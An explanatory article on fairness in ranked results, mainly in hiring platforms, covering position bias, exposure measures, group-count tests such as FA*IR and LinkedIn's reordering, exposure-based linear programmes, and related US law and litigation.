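# Fairness in ranked results: to the candidates who are ranked and to the viewers who see them

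## Candidates, viewers and the attention a ranking hands out

Research on fairness in ranking is a branch of algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated systems treat people justly. It covers systems that order people or things for a viewer, such as search engines, shops, music services and job sites. The order influences which of the ranked people or things get noticed, and it determines what the viewer has to choose from. Many of the field's examples come from hiring, partly because the same person can be ranked in one list and be the viewer of another.

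A software engineer looking for a new job can be both a candidate and a viewer on the same site. When a recruiter searches for a job title and some skills, and the engineer's profile comes back in fourth place, she is a candidate. She can reasonably ask the site for a fair share of the recruiter's attention, compared with the applicants above and below her. That evening, when she scrolls through the jobs the site recommends to her, she is the viewer, and she can ask to be shown the same jobs as a man with her experience. The employers advertising those jobs are now the candidates, and they can ask for a fair share of her attention.

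### Who is on which side

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, named the sides involved. Consumers receive recommendations, providers supply or stand behind the recommended objects, and the platform brings the two together and gains when they find each other. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, every product comes from the same source, so only the customers can be treated unfairly. Burke calls this fairness for consumers. His example of fairness for providers is Kiva, a site whose members make interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs around the world. The lenders get no direct benefit, so if Kiva were to recommend loans, fairness would concern how the capital is spread across the partners who submit them.

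A job site raises both questions. Burke would want men and women with similar qualifications to receive recommendations of jobs with similar rank and salary. He would also want the site to recommend jobs at minority-owned businesses to the most desirable job seekers as often as it recommends jobs at white-owned ones. Similarly, on a rental site, he would want minority tenants to see properties like those that white tenants see, and minority landlords to get well-qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords. Consumers (here, job seekers and tenants) can visit whenever they like, but providers (employers and landlords) have to wait for a suitable consumer to arrive, which may happen rarely for a small employer.

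In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) of LinkedIn call the party for whom the system makes recommendations the *viewer*. The *candidates* are whatever it recommends, which may be people, adverts, songs or news stories. A candidate and a provider can be different. In a list of jobs, the candidate is the advert and the provider is the employer who placed it, while in a recruiter's search the same person is both.

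The same person can be both a viewer and a candidate. LinkedIn's InstaJob system notifies job seekers about newly posted jobs. A job seeker is a viewer because she reads about a job. Yu and Saint-Jacques call job seekers candidates because the system scores them against one another and notifies only those who score high enough, giving them a chance to apply early. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone asking whether InstaJob is fair to a job seeker has to say which role they mean.

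### Relevance, and the rule of sorting by it

Platforms usually sort candidates by relevance, the estimated chance that a viewer will find a candidate suitable. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), an applicant has relevance 0.77 if 77% of the employers who issue a given query would find her suitable. Relevance therefore depends on the employers as much as on the applicant. If a man scores 0.80 for the same query, his lead might reflect greater skill, or it might reflect a preference for men among 3% of the employers.

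On a hiring platform, relevance also depends on what the candidate wants. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) explains that recruiter search, unlike ordinary web search, needs interest on both sides, so the paper counts a candidate's positive reply to a recruiter's message as a success. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a search works, based on LinkedIn's publications, some of them several years old. A search engine first retrieves members whose job titles, skills and work history match the query. A learned model then scores each member by combining estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether they are likely to respond, and ranks the members from highest score to lowest.

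The retrieval stage acts as a filter, a ranking with a cut-off below which candidates do not appear at all. InstaJob is also a filter, since only job seekers above a common threshold hear about the job. For a candidate, falling below the cut-off is much like coming last on a very long list, except that a patient viewer can still scroll to the end of the list.

Sorting by relevance follows a rule from library science, the Probability Ranking Principle, which ranks candidates from most to least likely to be relevant. Viewers give most of their attention to the top of a list, so they benefit most when the candidates most likely to be relevant are there. Singh and Joachims think it is natural for a library book to have few rights against a reader looking for a different one, but they think the case changes when the candidates are people who want a job.

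### How attention falls with rank

Position bias is the tendency of viewers to look at higher positions more than lower ones, whatever is placed there. It is hard to measure because a good platform puts its best candidates at the top. For example, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for spot work, the chance that a viewer marks a recommended entry as a favourite drops by about ten percentage points between place 1 and place 16. The platform did not randomise the order, so the drop reflects both position bias and differences between the entries.

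Randomly shuffling a ranking separates the effect of position on clicks from the effect of relevance. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) shuffled some lists of recommendations in two services for academic readers, Sowiport and JabRef, and compared click rates at each rank. In Sowiport, the top position drew 53% more clicks than it would have if position made no difference. In JabRef, it drew 87% more.

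Shuffling whole lists makes them worse for viewers, though. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a less disruptive method used at Thumbtack, a site where customers look for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. In half of all searches, the site picked one pair of positions, nearly always neighbours, and swapped the two professionals in them. Because the same professionals then appear in both positions, the ratio of the contact rates shows how much one position is worth relative to the other. Chaining these ratios together gave a curve for the whole list, which fell steeply over the first few positions and was almost flat between positions 11 and 19. The fall was much gentler than Thumbtack's earlier, unshuffled data had suggested. When the company used the corrected curve to reinterpret its professionals' past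 contact rates, the share of visitors who contacted somebody rose by 1.6%, although the new ranking model also contained a few other changes. Measuring position bias properly can help viewers too, since a system that learns from uncorrected contacts will go on promoting whoever was at the top before.

*Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of position without shuffling results. It uses past LinkedIn experiments that changed how the system predicted whether a person would *accept* an invitation to connect. These changes moved people up and down the list of suggested connections for reasons that, the researchers assume, had no direct effect on whether the viewer wanted to invite them. Moving up one place raised a person's chance of being invited by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points.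 The model assumes that each step up the list has the same effect, so given the shape of Thumbtack's curve, the figure is best read as an average.

*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on hiring itself, with 106,788 employers in an online market for remote work. Workers could bid for three places at the top of an employer's list of applications. The platform randomly assigned employers to see the winning bidders at the top with a label, at the top without one, or in the ordinary list as if nobody had bid. Comparing the unlabelled lists with the ordinary ones isolates the effect of place. A top-three place alone raised an application's chance of an interview by 20.3%, and of a hire by 32.5%, or about one percentage point. Workers bid on applications that were already strong (about twice as likely to lead to a hire even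 in the ordinary lists), so a weak applicant might gain less from a top place. These results are for interviews and hires, so the effect on employers' attention has to be inferred.

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked 142 online crowd workers to shortlist one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 invented applicants. If position had no influence and the applicants were alike, half of those shortlisted would come from the bottom half of the list. In jobs where the applicants had similar qualifications, 31% did. In jobs where qualifications varied widely, 18% did, but the lower half of those lists also held weaker applicants, so the 31% figure is the better guide to position bias. Showing full profiles without a click raised the bottom half's share from 22% to 27%. The researchers also interviewed 12 experienced recruiters. Most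 read from the top down, and four said that neither the order nor the applicants' demographics would affect their choice.

A conscientious recruiter can favour candidates near the top of a list because she gets tired, or because she stops once she has found enough qualified people. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) worked with the human resources staff of a large European company, who aimed to spend about a minute on each application. Some searched the whole pool, and others stopped early. They wanted people who met a set of basic requirements, and the order among those they selected was not necessarily important. If a screener who stops early needs one person and two applicants qualify, she takes whichever comes first and never opens the other file. In some searches at this company, the order came from a sorting field as arbitrary as the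 surname.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* reports an experiment that altered the rankings of a major search engine to see how clicks responded. Models in which some users click on the top results indiscriminately fitted the data poorly. Viewers do judge the results they look at, but the ranking influences how many they look at.

### Exposure and viewer utility

Two quantities turn all this into arithmetic. Give each position *j* a weight *v*(*j*), which stands for the share of viewers who look at that position. Let *P*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that the platform puts candidate *i* in position *j*. With an ordinary fixed order, one of these probabilities is 1 for each candidate and the rest are 0. With a randomised ranking, which draws the order by chance from chosen probabilities, they can take values in between. A candidate's exposure is the attention she can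 expect:

Exposure(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

Viewer utility is the value of the list to the person reading it. Writing *u*(*i*) for the relevance of candidate *i*, it adds up the relevance of every candidate, weighted by the attention that candidate receives:

Viewer utility = Σ*ᵢ* *u*(*i*) × Exposure(*i*)

The same attention appears in the formulas for candidates' exposure and viewers' utility. When a platform moves exposure from one candidate to another, the viewer's utility changes by the amount moved times the difference between the two candidates' relevance.

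Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. They weight position *j* by 1/log(1 + *j*), a convention from the evaluation of search engines. The job seeker from the opening can be the woman in fourth place when the list is sorted by relevance. With base-2 logarithms, that list looks like this.

| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Position weight, and so exposure |
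|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, but their average exposure is 0.71 and 0.39, respectively. Singh and Joachims describe the women as getting "30% less exposure", which is roughly the difference between the two exposure figures (0.32). Proportionally, the women get 45% less exposure than the men. The proportion is safer to quote because, unlike the difference, it doesn't depend on the base chosen for the logarithm.

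The example also shows why sorting by relevance is best for the viewer. The sorted list has a utility of 2.58. Swapping the man in third place with the woman in fourth lowers it by the difference in relevance (0.01) times the difference in weight (0.07), which is 0.0007. Any swap that puts a less relevant candidate above a more relevant one lowers utility in the same way, so a list that is out of order can be improved by undoing such swaps until it is sorted. This argument holds for any weights that fall with rank, but it doesn't establish how much the viewer gains from sorting. In this list, the swap raises the woman's exposure by 0.07 and lowers the list's utility for the recruiter by less than 0.1%.

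That 0.07 has to come from other candidates, because the weights of the six places add up to 3.30 in any order. The hiring experiment found something similar in real jobs. Employers who saw the paid-for applications at the top made no more hires in total, and the bidders gained at the expense of other applicants. A filter that shows the recruiter only the first three names makes the division more unequal, because it reduces the weights below third place to zero, leaving the women with no exposure while the men keep theirs.

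Fixed weights are a simplification because they assume that the attention fourth place receives doesn't depend on who is in the first three. A screener who stops at the first suitable person reaches fourth place only if the first three are unsuitable. The assumption that everyone reads down the list and stops at the first good result is not literally true either. At Thumbtack, when customers contacted exactly two professionals from a list, they contacted the lower one first about 30% of the time. The logarithmic curve is a convention, and Singh and Joachims note that a platform can replace it with weights it has measured.

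### Groups, individuals and what a viewer may be owed

Comparing 0.71 with 0.39 tests group fairness, which compares the averages of two groups. Individual fairness requires that similar candidates get similar treatment. The two tests can find different problems in the same list. The man in second place is one point less relevant than the man in first and gets 0.37 less exposure. The woman in fourth place is one point less relevant than the man in third and gets 0.07 less. The largest loss of exposure for a one-point difference therefore falls on a man, and comparing men with women won't detect it. Singh and Joachims note the same problem in their own method, since a rule that equalizes exposure between groups can leave the steep drop within a group unchanged. They point out that shrinking each group to one member turns the group rule into an individual one. Alvarez and colleagues got a related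 result when they simulated a screener who tires as she works. She met her quota for the protected group but still judged similar candidates differently.

Both kinds of comparison also apply to viewers. The utility formula captures only part of what viewers may be owed, because it scores one list at a time. A viewer may be owed results that are as useful to her as other viewers' results are to them. She may be owed the chance to see the same opportunities as others, as in Burke's example of showing jobs with similar salaries to similarly qualified men and women. She may also be owed an accurate picture of the world, since someone who searches for images of "CEO" may well assume that the share of women in the results matches the share of women in the job.

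## Counting places: how many of each group make the list

The simplest test of group fairness in a ranking is to count how many of the top places go to each group. In Singh and Joachims's example, three of the six applicants are women, but men take the first three places. The tester has to choose how far down the list to count and what share to expect for each group. The expected share might be the group's share of everyone in the pool (a standard researchers call statistical parity), its share of the people who meet the requirements, or a figure from a law or a company's own commitment.

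### Comparing the top ten, the top twenty and so on

A group's share of the places can depend heavily on how many places are counted. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a search for economists on XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. Women held 10% of the first ten places and 27% of the first forty.

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, count at several depths and combine the results. At the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on, they compare the protected group's share of the places so far with its share of the whole list. (A protected group is one that the law shields from discrimination.) They divide each gap by the logarithm of the depth, so that a gap in the top 10 counts twice as much as the same gap in the top 100. For a list of *N* people, *n* of them women, the measure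 is

rND = (1/*Z*) × Σ (1/log₂ *i*) × |(women in the top *i*)/*i* − *n*/*N*|, summed over *i* = 10, 20, 30, …

Here *Z* is the largest total a list with the same make-up could produce. A score of 0 means the shares match at every depth, and 1 means the list is as lopsided as possible.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and two of the women make the top 10. Women hold 20% of those places and 50% of the whole list, a gap of 0.3. At a depth of 20 the gap is always zero, because the count then covers everyone. The largest possible gap in the top 10 is 0.5, which occurs when it has no women, so the list with two women scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A list with eight women in the top 10 would also score 0.6, because the direction of the gap doesn't affect the score. The order within each block of ten doesn't affect it either, so a top 10 with five men followed by five women counts as perfectly balanced.

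Yang and Stoyanovich also tried replacing the simple gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It works for any number of groups. When they ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by a program's prediction of reoffending and compared black defendants with the rest, the list scored 0.44 on the simple gap but only 0.17 on the divergence. Ranking the same people by their number of prior arrests gave 0.23 and 0.04. Scores like these can show that one list is more lopsided than another, but they have no threshold above which a list counts as unfair.

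### A minimum for every prefix

Zehlike and colleagues use a statistical test to set that point. They imagine filling the list by tossing a coin for each place, with probability *p* that the place goes to the protected group. They then check every prefix of the real list, meaning the first *k* places for each *k*. The list fails if, in any prefix, the protected group has so few places that the coin would give it that few or fewer at most 10% of the time. With *p* = 0.5 and women as the protected group, the smallest numbers that pass are:

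| Places counted from the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first three places can all go to men, because three tosses in a row produce only men 12.5% of the time. Four tosses do so only 6.25% of the time, so the first four places need at least one woman. One woman is still enough for the first six places, because six tosses produce one woman or none 10.9% of the time. For seven places that probability falls to 6.25%, so the minimum rises to two.

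With *p* = 0.4, the test requires one woman in the first five places and two in the first nine. XING's list of copywriters failed because its first woman was in seventh place. The list of economists had a woman in first place but also failed, because the next nine people were all men.

Checking every prefix gives a fair list many chances to fail. A list of twelve generated by coin tosses would break one of the minimums above nearly 15% of the time, instead of 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for each prefix until a fair list has a 10% chance overall of failing by chance. For a list of 100 with *p* = 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.1 to about 0.02.

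The FA\*IR algorithm also uses the minimums to build a list. If the protected group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm gives the next place to the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from either group.

The sorted six-applicant list passes this test at *p* = 0.5, even though it gives women 45% less exposure than men. The table requires no women in the first three places and one by the fourth, which is where the first woman appears. Lowering the threshold only makes passing easier. On a list this short, the test can't distinguish bias from bad luck, yet the first few places get the most attention.

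### Caps and floors

In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let whoever runs the ranking set a minimum and maximum number of members of each group in the first k places, for any k. The system then looks for the most valuable list within those limits. In their example, the best unconstrained list of six people has three men in the first four places. The maximum there is two, so the best permitted list moves a woman up. With more than two groups, a maximum can stop one group from dominating without specifying which other groups should benefit.

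When each person belongs to only one group and the limits are all caps, a fast algorithm finds the best list. But people usually have a gender, an ethnicity and an age all at once. Celis and colleagues prove that once people can belong to three or more groups, even finding out whether any list satisfies all the caps is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their fast approximation can produce a list with up to twice as many people from a group as its cap allows. Researchers still use such limits. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026), which studies how to merge several rankings into one, defines a fair ranking by a floor and a cap on each group's places in the top *k*.

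### LinkedIn's recruiter search

In 2018 LinkedIn tested floors and caps in a working product. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that reorders the results of a recruiter's search after a model has scored them. The target is the gender mix of all members who match the search. If 40% of them are men, the first *k* places should hold at least 0.4*k* men, rounded down, and at most 0.4*k*, rounded up.

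The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its floor, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still under its cap. With the six applicants and a target of 50%, the top man (0.80) takes first place. The first two places must include a woman, so the top woman (0.77) comes second. Third place is open to either group and goes to the man with 0.79. Fourth place must go to a woman to meet the floor, so the woman with 0.76 takes it. The last two places follow the same pattern, with a man fifth and a woman sixth.

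DetGreedy always meets its floors with two or three groups but can fail with four. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the highest scorers, who take the first two places, come from the two small groups. Both large groups are then due a member by third place, but only one can have it. LinkedIn avoided this problem because it adjusted only for gender, which it inferred. Its system scored candidates in two rounds, and only the top candidates from the first went on to the second. LinkedIn reordered the candidates after each round. Reordering only the final list could not have brought back women cut in the first round.

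Geyik and colleagues measure the results with *skew*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top *k* to its target share. If men are 40% of the matching members but only 20% of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, and its ideal value is zero.

The online test ran for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, a random half of whom saw reordered results. The share of searches that met the floors in every prefix rose from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew over the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender went from about 23% fewer places than its target to about 1% fewer. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number that got a positive reply each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant.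 LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all Recruiter users worldwide. The test is good evidence that recruiters lost little, at least by these measures. The published figures don't split the messages by the recipient's gender, so we can't tell whether women heard from more recruiters.

LinkedIn's later publications put less weight on each group's share of the list. Yu and Saint-Jacques start from equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates and argue that other popular measures don't fit this principle. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates equal treatment by the model from equitable results for the product as a whole. When the system ranks people, the default test of equal treatment is predictive parity, under which people with the same score should have the same chance of success, whatever their group. The paper treats representative ranking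 as a way to promote equity, but leaves open whether LinkedIn still reorders results this way. Molecular Foundry's *An IDEA Seminar* (2024) announces a talk in which LinkedIn manager Sakshi Jain was to present the same two-part framework.

The audit by Behzad and colleagues casts some doubt on whether the reordering still works as LinkedIn described it in 2019. They collected results in early 2025 through Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and inferred gender mainly from first names. In nearly every job-specific search, women held a smaller share of the top 25 than of the full list. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average MinSkew was significantly worse than −0.011 at places 25, 50, 75 and 100. Under LinkedIn's 2019 floors, women could not be a whole place short of their target at any depth. The gaps may have arisen because LinkedIn has changed its rule, infers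 gender differently from the audit, or counts members whom Recruiter Lite hides.

The gaps had mostly disappeared by about place 75, which Behzad and colleagues take as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts somewhat for demographics. That evidence is fairly weak, because a group's share of the top *k* has to approach its share of the full list as *k* grows. When they repeated searches on consecutive days, women dropped out of the top 25 and the top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men, a difference that counting places on a single day can't detect.

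### Cut-offs and the law

For a filter, counting places means comparing pass rates. The 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure screens out that group disproportionately.

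With a cut-off after third place, no women on the sorted list pass, so the ratio is zero. On LinkedIn's alternating list, two of the three men and one of the three women pass, giving a ratio of 0.5, which still fails. No three-name shortlist from this pool can satisfy the rule, because three places can't be split evenly between two groups of three. With a cut-off after fourth place, the alternating list has a ratio of 1. The guidelines allow for small numbers like these, but the ratio depends on where the cut-off falls in larger pools too. The rule also doesn't account for the order of the people who pass. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes the broader point that fairness definitions designed for yes-or-no decisions don't fully carry over to an ordered shortlist.

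Federal support for the rule may be weakening. The legal term for this kind of group gap is disparate impact. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The report comes from a small AI news site, so it needs confirmation.

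New York City makes employers publish this kind of ratio. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first US law to regulate automated hiring tools. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In the six-applicant example the median is 0.775, with all the men above it and all the women below, so the ratio is zero. Reordering the list afterwards would not change those scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

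The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, warns of more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning is about enforcement in general, so it doesn't show that bias audits are a priority.

The best-known court case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about a filter. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, in 2023. He claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

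Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. The ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called it "odd" for California-based Workday to argue that the state's civil rights laws don't apply. On October 1, Mills still listed the case as a test of whether vendors of AI tools can face discrimination claims under state law.

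### The objection from merit

A common objection to floors and caps is that they are quotas, which put group membership ahead of merit. The man with a relevance of 0.78 has a good case for this objection. He is third on the sorted list but fifth on the alternating one, below two women with lower scores. If the recruiter stops after three names, a woman with 0.77 gets in instead of him only because the rule takes gender into account. Alternating reduces the list's utility to the recruiter by only 0.16%, but it reduces the man's exposure by 23%. Zehlike and colleagues measure utility person by person so that anyone can see who bears the loss.

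The choice of target answers part of the objection. LinkedIn took its target from the members who matched the search, so the floor for women is low if few women have the required skills. But people who match a search can still differ in how well they would do the job. If men in that pool really are stronger on average, a proportional target will place some weaker candidates above stronger ones.

Defenders of floors also reply that the scores themselves may be biased. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of pilots ranked by flight hours. If black pilots get fewer chances to fly, they will have fewer hours and rank lower as a result. If a similar bias produced the gap between 0.78 and 0.77, the man has no claim to the higher place. This reply works only if the bias exists and is about as large as the target implies. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't determine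 whether a group ranks low for good reasons. They expect the user to know that the reasons are bad, and to choose *p*.

### Equal counts, unequal attention

Even people who accept the target have a reason to object to the alternating list. Women hold half of the first two, four and six places, but their average exposure is 0.47, compared with 0.63 for men. This is 25% lower, whereas on the sorted list women's exposure is 45% lower than men's. The gap remains because a man comes first in every pair, and about 79% of it comes from the first pair.

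A list that ran woman, man, woman, man, woman, man would satisfy the same floors and caps but give the men less exposure. DetGreedy chooses between the two lists by score. If the best man scores slightly higher than the best woman in most searches, men will usually get first place, and the gap in exposure won't average out over time. A site could instead toss a coin in each search to decide which group goes first, which would bring both groups' average exposure to 0.55. A check that only counts places would pass both this policy and one that always starts with a man, because every list from either meets the floors and caps.

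## Dividing attention: exposure that is equal or in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims apply the fairness rule directly to exposure, which a count of places does not measure. The platform supplies the relevance scores, the position weights and a rule for how the groups should share exposure. Their method then finds the ranking most useful to the viewer among those that obey the rule.

No fixed order of these six people divides exposure equally between the three men and the three women, so the usual solution is to randomise the ranking. The weights of the six places add up to 3.30, so an equal division would give each group 1.65. But the group that holds first place gets 1.74 even if its other two members take the two worst places.

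### From placement probabilities to a lottery

Six people can stand in 720 different orders, and twenty people in more than two billion billion. Searching for the best mixture of so many orders would be hopeless. Singh and Joachims avoid the search because exposure and viewer utility both depend only on the placement probabilities *P*(*i*, *j*). For six applicants, these form a square table of 36 numbers. The best table maximises viewer utility,

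Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *u*(*i*) × *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*),

under these conditions:

- each candidate's probabilities add up to 1, because everyone has to land somewhere;
- each place's probabilities add up to 1, because a place holds one person;
- every probability lies between 0 and 1;
- the fairness rule holds.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems quickly. A fairness rule fits into the programme as long as it is a weighted sum too, of the form

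Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *f*(*i*) × *P*(*i*, *j*) × *g*(*j*) = *h*

To make the average exposure of men and women equal, *f* is 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, *g* is the position weight, and *h* is 0. For the six applicants, this table is a solution:

| Applicant | Relevance | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.80 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
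| Woman | 0.77 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Man | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Woman | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Man | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.37 |
| Woman | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.37 |

A site can't show an employer a table of probabilities, so the last step turns the table into a lottery over ordinary lists. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is always possible. For *N* candidates, the lottery never needs more than (*N* − 1)² + 1 lists, which is 26 for six people. The table above needs only two, the alternating list that starts with a man and the alternating list that starts with a woman, each with a probability of one half. The fair coin from the counting example is therefore at least as good for the employer as any other lottery that equalises exposure for these applicants.

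The site draws a list each time somebody searches. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

### Three rules for the same six people

Exposure(M) and Exposure(W) are the average exposure of the men and the women, and *U*(M) and *U*(W) are their average relevance. Singh and Joachims offer three rules and don't claim that any of them is right for every application.

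Equal exposure, which they call demographic parity, ignores relevance altogether:

Exposure(M) = Exposure(W)

Proportional exposure gives each group attention in line with its average relevance:

Exposure(M) / *U*(M) = Exposure(W) / *U*(W)

On the sorted list, the men's side of this equation is about 1.75 times the women's. The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, so the rule requires average exposures of 0.56 and 0.54. Choosing between two lists at random achieves this if the list led by a man is shown 57% of the time and the list led by a woman 43%.

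Proportional clicks goes one step further along the chain, from attention to what candidates get out of it. Singh and Joachims assume that a viewer clicks on a candidate if she looks at that position and finds the candidate suitable. A candidate's expected click rate is then exposure times relevance, and the rule applies to each group's average click rate, CTR:

CTR(M) / *U*(M) = CTR(W) / *U*(W)

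For the six applicants, this rule leads back to an almost exactly fair coin, although it looks stricter than proportional exposure. The click rate already includes relevance, and dividing it by the group's relevance mostly cancels that out. The result is an average of the group's exposure, weighted slightly toward its more relevant members. If each group has only one member, relevance cancels completely and the rule requires equal exposure for everyone, regardless of relevance. Singh and Joachims therefore doubt that the rule makes sense for individuals.

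All three rules treat the relevance scores as correct, or at least as the best available. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, point out that this matters most for the proportional rules, because a score that is too low leads to a smaller share of attention. Equal exposure suits people who think the groups' scores differ for reasons that shouldn't count.

### The borrowed legal names

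Singh and Joachims call proportional exposure the "disparate treatment" constraint and proportional clicks the "disparate impact" constraint. They explain the first term by analogy with a medical trial, comparing showing a candidate to the treatment and a click to its effect. US discrimination law also uses both terms, but with different meanings.

In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) explain that the main question in a legal claim of disparate treatment is whether an intent to discriminate motivated the decision. A ratio of exposure to relevance can't determine this. They add that software has no intent of its own, and they doubt whether the concept applies to algorithms at all.

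*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) notes that disparate impact, the kind of group gap that the four-fifths rule is used to detect, can arise without any intent to discriminate. Xiang and Raji stress that unequal outcomes are only the start of a case. The employer can still justify the practice by a legitimate business need, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. Whether a platform satisfies Singh and Joachims's constraint therefore doesn't determine whether it would win in court.

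The programme could itself be disparate treatment in the legal sense, since it uses each applicant's gender to decide where she is ranked. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that systems trained to meet a fairness constraint can count as disparate treatment even when they aren't given the group label, because the legal tests depend on systematic behaviour. US law also protects men and women equally, so the man with a relevance of 0.78 could sue. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Some scholars conclude that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards may be illegal too. Xiang and Raji report that others read the case narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the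 test, which is rarely true of people in a ranking.

### When one group scores far lower

The six applicants are an easy case because their scores are close. Singh and Joachims also consider a pool in which the men's relevances are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the women's are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. For each pool, the table gives the utility the employer loses under each rule, as a share of the utility of the sorted list.

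| Rule | Average exposure, original pool (men, women) | Cost, original pool | Cost, hard pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43% | 21% |
| Proportional exposure | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.40% | no solution |
| Proportional clicks | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43% | 16% |

Equal exposure ignores relevance, so it ranks the candidates in both pools by a fair coin toss. In the hard pool, this puts someone whom 97% of employers would find unsuitable at the top of half the lists.

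Proportional exposure fails for the opposite reason. The men are on average about 40 times as relevant as the women, so the rule requires 40 times the exposure. With these position weights, the men can get at most 1.8 times the women's exposure, by taking the top three places, so even sorting by relevance gives the women more than the rule allows. Singh and Joachims note that adding candidates from the stronger group or from neither group can make the rule possible to satisfy, because a longer list allows a wider gap in exposure. Still, the rule needs a fallback for short lists of very unequal candidates, where it can have no solution.

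The proportional clicks rule can be satisfied, but the resulting ranking is odd. Nearly all the women's clicks come from the one with a relevance of 0.03, so the ranking that satisfies the rule with the least loss of quality has her share the first two places with the best man while the other two women stay at the bottom.

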